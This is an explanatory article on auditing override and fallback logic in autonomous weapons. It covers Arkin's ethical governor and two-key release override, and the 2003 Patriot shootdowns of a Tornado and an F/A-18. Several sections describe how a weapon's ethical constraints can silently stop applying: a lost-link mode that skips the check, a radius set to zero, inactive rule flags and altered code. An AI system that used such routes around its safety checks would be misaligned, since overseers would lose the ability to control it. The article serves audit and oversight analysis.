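# Verifying and auditing override and fallback logic in autonomous weapons

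## Constraints, overrides and fallback modes in a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Engineers can program it with rules that forbid unlawful attacks, for instance on a hospital. The same weapon may also have ways to bypass those rules, such as a command that lets the operator fire anyway, a setting that turns a rule off, or an emergency mode for when the radio or a sensor fails. Override and fallback logic determines when a rule stops applying and what replaces it. Anyone who wants to know whether a prohibition holds has to examine this logic too.

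Warships have carried automatic guns to defend against incoming missiles since about 1980. The crew switches the gun on and supervises it, but the gun finds and shoots at the missile itself because a person would usually react too slowly. The United States counts such weapons as autonomous. Its definition, which appears in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that can engage a target without further input, even if an operator supervises them and can override them.

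Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's expert group, provisionally describes them as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, which is close to the American description. According to a machine-made UN transcript, the group's chair said this covers a weapon that chooses for itself within a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, but not one that personnel send against a particular formation they have identified themselves.

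None of this is binding law yet. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but could not agree to negotiate a binding one (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). A presidential memo of June 2026 ordered an update to the American text (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Tan argued for modest revision of its definitions (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

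### The law behind the constraints

The rules that engineers would most like to encode come from international humanitarian law, the part of the laws of war that governs how armies fight. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), set out the main ones:

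- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, nobody may launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack: the people who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected.

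Hospitals have special protection. They lose it only if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning has been ignored.

These duties fall on people, and Boulanin and colleagues note that people, not the weapon, answer for violations. "Encoding the law" is an odd project for that reason, and also because a weapon works from technical indicators such as sensor readings and stored target profiles, while "excessive" is a judgement of value about two things with no common unit. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concluded that no known system of this kind could assess proportionality. The experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether better technology could change that. Some expected more sophisticated weapons to overcome the difficulty, while others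 held that the law requires a person's judgement however good the machine is.

The rules can also become outdated, because programmers write them before the attack and the facts change afterwards. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus whose legal status changes while its appearance stays the same, because it carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the strike.

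Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for political or tactical reasons, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. Commanders revise them from one mission to the next. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, lists them separately from the law of war. The difference matters for overrides because a commander may properly lift a restriction that headquarters added last week, but not the ban on attacking civilians. If the software keeps both in one list, and one command suspends the whole list, lifting the restriction also lifts the ban.

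### A robot near a hospital

In an invented case, a tracked robot with a machine gun guards a road at the edge of a town. Software picks out armed vehicles in the images from the robot's camera, and an operator watches from a console connected to the robot by radio. A hospital stands beside the road, so the builders have included a rule that forbids any shot whose line of fire passes within 200 metres of the hospital.

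That rule is an ethical constraint, which is a rule in the weapon's software that forbids or limits an attack and usually comes from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The law does not specify 200 metres. The builders chose that figure because a computer can measure a distance on a map but cannot measure what is "excessive". According to Nallur, an ordinary rule typically specifies what a system may do in a given context, whereas a constraint specifies what must not happen.

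The machine-ethics component is the part of the software that checks a proposed action against the constraints before the robot carries it out. The best-known example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. On the normal path, the targeting software proposes a shot, the component works out the line of fire on its map, and then it either blocks the shot or passes it to the gun. The constraint here works as a veto, but some designs allow violations. Nallur describes a planner for an autonomous aircraft that looks for a plan with no ethical violations and, if none exists, takes the plan with the fewest, so the aircraft can break a rule even when nobody has overridden it.

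The console has two buttons. One issues a stop override, a command that prevents the weapon from firing even when its constraints allow it. The other issues a release override, which lets the weapon fire even when its constraints forbid it. The robot also has a fallback mode, behaviour it switches to when something it normally relies on fails. The failure might be ten seconds of silence on the radio, a dead camera, or an operator who does not answer a prompt. A person issues an override, whereas a condition in the software starts a fallback mode, possibly without anyone knowing.

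It helps to write the logic down. Let P mean that the targeting software proposes a shot, C that the constraint allows it, R that the release override is on, and S that the stop override is on. On the normal path:

fires = P and (C or R) and not S

In this version stop beats release if both are on. Another builder could have ranked them the other way round, and the two consoles would look the same. Now suppose that a different team wrote the mode for a lost radio link, with the aim of letting the robot defend itself when it is alone:

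fires = P

C no longer appears because this team never called the machine-ethics component. R and S are also absent because a button press cannot arrive when the link is down.

### Four ways the hospital rule can cease to govern

An order can lift a constraint. When the operator presses release, the component still computes that the shot is forbidden, but the gun fires anyway. The override may be lawful or criminal, but a person chose it at a known moment, and a decent log will record that choice.

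A setting can disable the component. Suppose somebody changes the 200-metre radius to zero for a firing exercise on an empty range, and nobody changes it back. Weeks later the component still runs, but it approves every shot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) counts it as a strength of rule-based designs that engineers can check the values the customer can set against more general principles. That check would catch this error only if someone had written down a general principle that a radius of zero would break, and nobody has done so for this robot.

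A failure can move the robot into a mode that doesn't apply the rule. For example, if the enemy jams the radio, the lost-link mode starts and the formula reduces to P, even though the constraint is still in memory, unaltered and switched on. Because nobody gave an order or changed a setting, this is the easiest of the four to overlook when reviewing the constraint's code.

An intruder, an insider, or a supplier who ships a careless update could also alter the code, with or without malice. Nallur discusses a small humanoid robot whose experimenters gave it safety laws in the form of numerical penalties, and notes that even a typing error could have completely reversed its priorities. Charisi and colleagues add that builders might design a system to behave unethically from the start.

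The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, lists what can make such weapons fail. The list, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, includes human error, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack.

Suppose the builders have proved that the robot, in normal mode with release off, fires only if C is true. Even a flawless proof gives no assurance about any path that bypasses the check, and each of the four events defeats it in a different way. The order turns release on and the jamming takes the robot out of normal mode, so in both cases the theorem's conditions no longer hold. The changed setting leaves the theorem true but useless, because C no longer has anything to do with the hospital. After the code is altered, the theorem describes a program that is no longer in the robot.

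### Why build overrides and fallbacks at all

Hardly anyone would want to leave out the stop override, even though omitting the exceptions is an obvious response. The duty to call off an attack when the target turns out to be civilian can't be met unless someone is able to stop the attack, and Boulanin and colleagues list deactivation among the controls that users of these weapons need.

The release override is harder to defend, but there is a real case for it, because constraints will sometimes block shots they should allow and a person on the spot may know better. The hospital may have moved last month without the map being updated. A vehicle may be firing on a patrol from 150 metres beyond the building, and a careful soldier could lawfully shoot back. Nallur points out that the designer of a rule-based system has to choose its rules in advance, so unforeseen situations are bound to cause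 trouble.

The operator may know more than the software, depending on where the operator's knowledge comes from. If the patrol has radioed that the building is empty, the operator knows something the software does not. If the operator has only the robot's camera picture and the same old map, pressing the release button to let the robot fire adds authority to the decision but no information. The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two buttons: wrongly pressing stop loses a target and could get the patrol killed, while wrongly pressing release may send bullets into a hospital ward.

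Fallback modes are easier to justify. Enemies jam radios, cameras get mud on them, and operators are sometimes hit. The robot will do something when that happens, and a builder who writes no fallback mode leaves that behaviour to chance.

People disagree about what the robot should do when its link drops. A fail-safe design stops firing after a failure, so the robot would lock its gun. The opposite design keeps attacking after a failure, so the robot would continue to attack the vehicles on the road. Soldiers quickly notice the drawback of a fail-safe design, which is that an enemy who can jam the radio can switch the robot off. Whether a design is fail-safe is also separate from whether it enforces the constraint. A robot that keeps attacking after the link drops might still apply the hospital rule to every shot, if its builders routed the lost-link mode through the machine-ethics component.

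### Verification, validation and audit

Verification means establishing that a system meets its written specification. For the robot, the specification might be that in every mode, unless the operator has pressed release, no shot passes within 200 metres of a hospital on the map. Engineers can test this or try to prove it. One method of proof is model checking, in which they build a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and check whether the robot's actions could ever break the requirement. Nallur objects that this method assumes somebody has foreseen the context. The words "in every mode" also matter, because without them the robot with the bad lost-link mode could pass.

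Validation means establishing that the specification is right for the real task. This includes checking whether 200 metres is enough for this gun, whether the map shows the field clinic that opened in a school on Tuesday, and whether the rule should cover ambulances on the road. A robot can pass verification and still fire into the clinic if the clinic is missing from the specification.

In an audit, someone independent of the builder and the user examines what the system can do and what it has done. The robot's auditor would want a list of every mode, showing which ones call the machine-ethics component, the names of those who can change the radius, the record of each press of the release button, and evidence that the program in the robot is the one the engineers verified. Charisi and colleagues name three groups that need assurance about a machine's ethical behaviour: designers, users and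 the regulators who act for society. The designers have the source code and the users have the logs, but a regulator, or an inspector from another country, starts with neither and has to get them from the people being audited.

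## The operator override in Arkin's ethical governor

The best-documented design for overriding an ethical constraint comes from Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. His group described the design in two technical reports in 2009. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan) presents the component that blocks forbidden shots. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan) presents the responsibility advisor, which briefs the operator before a mission and handles overrides. Both prototypes ran in the laboratory's mission simulator.

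### How the governor reaches a verdict

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call the ethical governor a "bolt-on" component in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), a later account of the same work.

In their notation the robot's controller proposes a response ρ. If ρ belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, which means no shot, or with an acceptable alternative. Otherwise ρ goes through unchanged. The governor finds out which case applies by working through a fixed sequence:

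1. It gathers evidence. One module takes the sensor data, the proposed response and mission data such as the boundaries of the area, and turns them into logical assertions, for example that the target is near a medical facility. It recomputes these each time the controller proposes something.
2. It checks the identification. The perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ, the robot may not engage.
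3. It tests the forbidding constraints, or prohibitions. All of them must come out false, so a single true one blocks the shot.
4. It tests the obligating constraints, which come from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack. At least one has to come out true.
5. It looks for a proportionate way to attack. If it finds one, the robot fires.

The sequence runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility. If a check fails, the governor sends a suppression message to the last gateway before the weapon. The robot then continues its mission, and the planning software and the operator are notified of the constraint that blocked the shot. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot signals friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

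The fourth step is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. Arkin and colleagues wanted every lethal action to trace back to an obligation that a person had written and an operator had accepted, because that makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

The proportionality search begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software goes through the positions from which that weapon could destroy it, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings for the rest. It keeps the least harmful position. If even that position would cause too much harm relative to the target's importance, the software tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the shot.

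The governor uses a lookup table to decide how much collateral damage is too much. Each target has a military necessity rating from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at 1, low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. It therefore excludes no level of damage for a target rated 5, although the prohibitions still apply. The designers note that these values are hypothetical. Because there is no common unit for judging whether damage is "excessive", someone must set in advance how much damage each level of necessity permits.

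In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, and selects one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

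The 2009 pseudocode for the main sequence goes straight from the proportionality search to "engage target", with no branch for a failed search. In the accompanying text, the governor blocks the shot in that case, and the 2012 version of the pseudocode adds the missing branch. An engineer who used the 2009 pseudocode as the specification could have verified a program that lets the robot fire when no proportionate shot exists.

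### One constraint, field by field

Each constraint is a small record. The one that protects the cemetery contains the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

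The general format also has a classification field, which only helps the software order constraints. The verdict depends on each constraint's type, its logical form and whether it is active. The descriptions are for people, and the operator reads them on the advisor's screen.

Nothing in the record guarantees that the sentence and the formula mean the same thing, and here they don't. The sentence bans attacks on cultural property, while the formula bans attacks on any identified target close to it. The formula is more cautious in this case, but one that protected less than its description would look just as good to the operator. Arkin and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by holding both the person who writes the rules of engagement and the second person who translates them into machine-readable form responsible for the result.

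### The exclusive-or table

The governor's verdict ends up in a single variable, the permission to fire, which is either true (T) or false (F). An operator override reverses it. In logic this is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = governor's setting XOR operator override

| Row | Governor's setting | Operator override | Final permission | Result |
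|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | The system does not fire |
| 2 | F | T | T | The operator makes the system fire against the governor's advice |
| 3 | T | F | T | The system is obligated to fire |
| 4 | T | T | F | The operator cancels the permission to fire |

In row 1, the governor withholds permission to fire and the operator does not override it, as in the funeral example. Row 2 is the release override, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledge could lead to atrocities. Row 3 is the ordinary engagement, in which the operator does not intervene. It involves an obligation because the governor grants permission only when an obligating constraint is true. Row 4 is the stop override, for an operator who thinks the robot is about to hit the wrong target.

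Arkin described two controls to Communications of the ACM, a "big red button" for stopping and a "positive override" for forcing a shot. The table has only one override input for both, so its effect depends on the governor's setting. This is dangerous if the setting changes after the operator has acted.

### What the operator has to do

The operator can stop the weapon alone from the console, and the override takes effect immediately. The advisor should show which obligations the operator is setting aside, but the operator doesn't have to read an explanation first.

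A release takes much longer. Arkin and colleagues adapted a two-key rule from safety precepts that the US government and industry had drawn up for unmanned systems. Two authorised parties must each send a separate, validated message, in the right order, and neither message may originate on the robot's launching platform. Ideally, they are the operator and the operator's immediate superior.

The advisor also shows the operator each constraint that the shot would violate, with an explanation, any relevant expert opinion and, on request, the underlying law. The operator has to tick off each violation separately. The software keeps checking the constraints after the override. If it still finds a violation when the operator is about to fire, it displays another warning before the trigger works.

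After an override, the system logs it and sends a message to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers hoped that an operator who knew this would think harder before overriding. The message can't stop the shot because it goes out only after the override. In Arkin's account to the magazine, the lawyers use the message to review the action afterward.

In this scheme, an override also means that the robot no longer counts as autonomous. It becomes an extension of the soldier, so the people who issued the override take on all the responsibility for what the robot does.

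An inspector would have to resolve an ambiguity about what the override changes. According to the text, an operator may remove one constraint and leave the others in force, but in the table the override reverses the final verdict. Suppose a target is near both a mosque and a hospital, and the operator has good reason to lift only the rule about the mosque. If the software removes that constraint and runs the checks again, the hospital rule still blocks the shot. If it reverses the final variable, the robot fires, even though the two versions could have identical screens.

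### Walzer's catastrophe, and the option of leaving the override out

If the constraints encode the law, a command to fire anyway needs justification. Arkin and colleagues take theirs from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In their summary, Walzer recognises four attitudes to the laws of war: ignoring them whenever the benefits seem large enough, letting them erode because the cause is urgent, obeying them whatever the consequences, and breaking them only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The designers want the robot itself always to obey the law, but they would leave the last option open to humans. In Walzer's view, the victims' rights still stand when someone overrides them, so whoever does so must bear the guilt.

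This argument doesn't fit the mechanism very well. It concerns extreme emergencies, but no part of the software tests whether a catastrophe is imminent. The report assigns decisions in such emergencies to "a human commander or statesman", yet the keys would ideally belong to the operator and one superior. The argument also leaves out the more ordinary case of an outdated map. An operator who fires because the map is outdated isn't necessarily breaking the law, but would go through the same procedure as one who appeals to Walzer and so admits to breaking it.

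The designers write that they do not generally recommend the release override and that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". Without it, they argue, the system can err only on the side of not firing. This is too strong, because a governor that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier can permit an unlawful attack without an override. Omitting the override would remove one way of firing unlawfully, but it would not correct errors in the evidence the governor relies on.

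### Settings that change the verdict without an override

All of the safeguards on a release apply only after the governor refuses permission. If it grants permission, there is nothing to override, so no second person has to agree and no lawyer receives a message. Several ordinary settings can determine whether the governor grants or refuses permission.

The activity field is the most direct. The governor retrieves only the active constraints, so one marked inactive has no effect on the mission. The field is useful because planners can store many rules of engagement and switch on the ones that apply. The 2009 design also uses it to designate operator overrides. But if the cultural-landmark rule had been inactive when the drone reached the funeral, and the other checks had favoured an attack, the governor would have granted permission. The case would then have moved from the first row of the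 table to the third, and an investigator who searched the log for overrides would have found none.

Certainty thresholds work similarly. Planners set a separate threshold for each class of target before the mission. Suppose the perception software is 70 per cent sure that a vehicle is military. A threshold of 90 per cent would block the attack, while a threshold of 60 per cent would send the vehicle on to the next check, even though the constraints are the same in both cases.

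Someone can also edit the rules. The design stores the laws of war in long-term memory, since they rarely change, and the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory. Changes to long-term memory need two-key permission, a safeguard that depends on the people and equipment controlling the keys. The designers don't specify whether marking a long-term rule inactive counts as such a change.

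The software can also change its own constraint set through a component called the ethical adaptor. Arkin and colleagues would allow these changes only between missions and would have the advisor explain each one to the operator.

The briefing before a mission would reveal some of these changes, because the operator must review and accept every obligating constraint in short-term memory. The check on prohibitions is weaker because the advisor displays only those added or changed since the operator's last training and relies on that training for the rest. An auditor would therefore need a copy of the activity fields, thresholds and necessity ratings loaded for each mission, as well as the record of overrides.

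### What the feasibility test covered

Arkin and colleagues had implemented only part of the responsibility advisor when they tested it. An experimenter played a naive user who logs in and tries to start a mission. The user enters a name, a military identity number and a training date, and a stand-in for the military network checks them. After choosing a mission, the user reads the obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and then any prohibitions that have changed. Finally, the user types their name to complete the authorisation.

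They tested the advisor in two scenarios based on real events. The first, the cemetery scenario, re-enacted a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The advisor correctly displayed an obligation to fire on such targets and a prohibition on doing so near cultural property. The second came from a video of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the one they had wounded. Here the advisor displayed the obligations towards prisoners.

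The test showed that the software could display the right text before a mission. Nobody used the override during the test, so it provides no evidence on how long the two-key procedure takes, whether operators read the warnings or click through them, or whether the prospect of a lawyer's review deters anyone. The two simulated drone missions don't provide that evidence either, because they tested the governor's own verdicts and nobody tried to reverse them. The designers planned further experiments on whether advised users follow the law more closely than unadvised ones.

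### Objections and replies

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher in Hong Kong, argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's steam engine governor is misleading and dangerous because it overlooks a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within safe limits, but an army may want to take the very shot that the ethical governor blocks. Matthias concluded that this clash makes effective control impossible in the proposed form.

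"Impossible" is too strong if armies have their own reasons to obey the law. Arkin gave Communications of the ACM several such reasons, including war-crimes charges, troop morale and the hostility of local people. But the release override does hand the decision back to the party with the conflicting interest, because both keys belong to the same chain of command, which is under pressure to complete the mission.

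Matthias also accused Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, he cited the Kosovo rules of engagement that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilian objects, but another makes an enemy aircraft flying in enemy territory a legitimate target, which on his reading would include civil airliners. The governor can handle this particular contradiction if it recognises the airliner as civilian, because it tests prohibitions before obligations and one prohibition that applies is enough to stop the attack. His broader point still holds, since an army writes its own rules of engagement and may write them in its own favour.

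Matthias also objected to secrecy. He asked who had read the program and confirmed that it follows the rules, and noted that the enemy, too, has an interest in moral treatment. He wanted independent outsiders to build the moral component and the public to be able to read it. Arkin's design partly meets this demand because its rules are explicit formulas that a person can examine, but that person is an operator or officer on the side using the weapon. A message to international authorities would show that someone had used an override, but not which rules or settings were in force at the time.

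Matthias's objection about dissent applies most directly to the override. Human soldiers sometimes refuse immoral orders, and he pointed to Germans who saved lives that way under the Nazis. Arkin and colleagues answer "an unequivocal yes" to whether a robot should refuse an unethical order, but their design lets two authorised people override the refusal. A human soldier who refuses may be punished, but officers cannot directly make the soldier fire.

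In an older dispute about responsibility, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must answer for a possible war crime, and it would be unjust to blame a commander for what the machine did. Matthias had earlier described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns, because its operator can no longer predict what it will do and can't fairly be blamed. Arkin and colleagues reply that the responsibility advisor makes explicit who is responsible at every stage, and that the ethical components use readable rules and do not learn during a mission.

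That is a reasonable answer for the governor itself, but it doesn't cover the perception software, which supplies the governor's evidence and may well have learned to recognise targets from examples. An operator who has accepted every obligation on the screen still can't predict when that software will mistake a bus for a military vehicle. Making operators sign for a risk also doesn't give them control over it, which was Sparrow's and Matthias's complaint.

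The design assumes that a robot can tell lawful targets from others with a known degree of certainty. Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people eventually. In a 2017 chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin wrote that ethical rules are abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict, and estimated that battlefield use was likely "a decade or two away". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses thought experiments from mathematical logic and computer science to argue that moral behaviour in machines has fundamental limits, however good the engineering.

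*Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* objects to the research itself as an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes developing such weapons look legitimate. On that view, a better override would only make the problem worse.

Arkin generally replies by comparing robots with human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims only that robots could behave better, not perfectly. He relies heavily on a 2006 US Surgeon General's office survey of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and just under 10 per cent reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

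These figures show room for improvement, but they can't show that a robot would achieve it. They also weaken the case for the release override, because the people who would hold the keys come from the same forces. A superior who wouldn't report a killing might also agree to turn the second key. The automatic message to the lawyers seems the more valuable safeguard, since it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report a comrade.

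It is unclear whether any military has adopted the design. When Communications of the ACM asked about the Pentagon's plans, Arkin replied that he had handed the project in and received little or no feedback.

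## Patriot in 2003: automatic engagement and the human veto

Arkin's group never tested its override in use, but the Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, provides some wartime evidence about whether operators stop a bad shot in time. Its operators can halt an engagement and even abort a missile in flight. Yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery.

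### Two modes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it.

With P for a proposed shot and S for a stop order, as before, let A mean that an operator has authorised the shot and L that a launcher is ready. In simplified form:

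semi-automatic: fires = P and A and L

automatic: fires = P and L and not S

An operator who hesitates or misses something therefore prevents a shot in the first mode and permits one in the second.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are more often ambiguous. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that by 2003 the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army trained operators to trust the software.

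### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was 2.48 a.m. local time, and the pilot had just begun his descent from about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, gives the sequence:

1. A Patriot battery that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft.
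2. The software matched its flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and received no answer.
4. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

The challenge in the third step is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the flight and the navigator had checked the switches, so the airmen had no reason to use the procedures for a failed IFF.

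All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Having them might not have made a difference on this flight, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. They also included the lack of an IFF reply. This was not fail-safe, because a fault in a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment counted as evidence that the aircraft was an enemy missile.

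The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been a missile.

The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they chose to fire, but it does not name the battery's operating mode. Hawley, by contrast, traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. An investigator would need to know which account is right, because accepting a wrong recommendation is a different error from failing to interrupt an automatic sequence.

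### A fallback in procedure

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit, not the weapon, was working largely on its own.

The poor link kept the crew from seeing the wider picture of the airspace and may have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

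With little help from outside, the Patriot crew relied on what their own radar showed, and the self-defence rules allowed them to fire on that basis. This fallback was in the procedures, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that the software changed its behaviour because the link was poor. Drones that lose their link often follow a programmed response, which an inspector can look for in the code, but finding the Patriot fallback would have required reading the rules of engagement and asking which equipment had arrived.

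The same rules would have allowed a fully connected battery to fire within the same minute. But without the missing equipment, the crew was unlikely to hear from anyone else that the screen was wrong. The equipment would have only partly solved this, because Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share and match their tracks, according to the Defense Science Board.

US Central Command's investigation blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, including the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following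 its self-defence rules of engagement". The crew obeyed the rules, so a check on compliance alone would have found nothing wrong.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, apparently to check targets again before anything fired. In the notation above, L was now false, so the system could select a target but not shoot at it.

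On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from the Karbala area. According to Central Command's findings, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

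Hawley describes that order differently. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The software had already selected a target and nobody had ordered a stop, so readying the launchers, which made L true, was enough to fire. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a news story from the time, supports Hawley's account. It quotes a statement from the investigation that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status".

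The standby setting, which was meant to give people a second decision, made an order to prepare have the effect of an order to fire. An auditor of such a weapon would need to check what each command does in every mode, because the command's wording alone would not have revealed that effect.

The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command said the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and that the Patriot interceptor then found the F/A-18 with its own seeker. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. If that is right, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because the same interference could have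 misled both.

People could still have stopped the interceptors after launch. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and a product of hindsight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war and mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few real missiles, however, the two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

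A crew that trusts the system because it almost always identifies aircraft correctly can therefore trust an alarm far too much. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that with about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

The board also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

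### Automation bias and the crews

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, and says that it leads operators to monitor less carefully and trust the output uncritically. His team looked for the causes of this bias in 2004, after the general in charge of air defence asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

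The team read documents, interviewed people and observed training and operations. They concluded that designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for mistakes, which people do badly when almost nothing happens for hours. Operators who rarely control a system themselves are also slower to notice a problem and take over.

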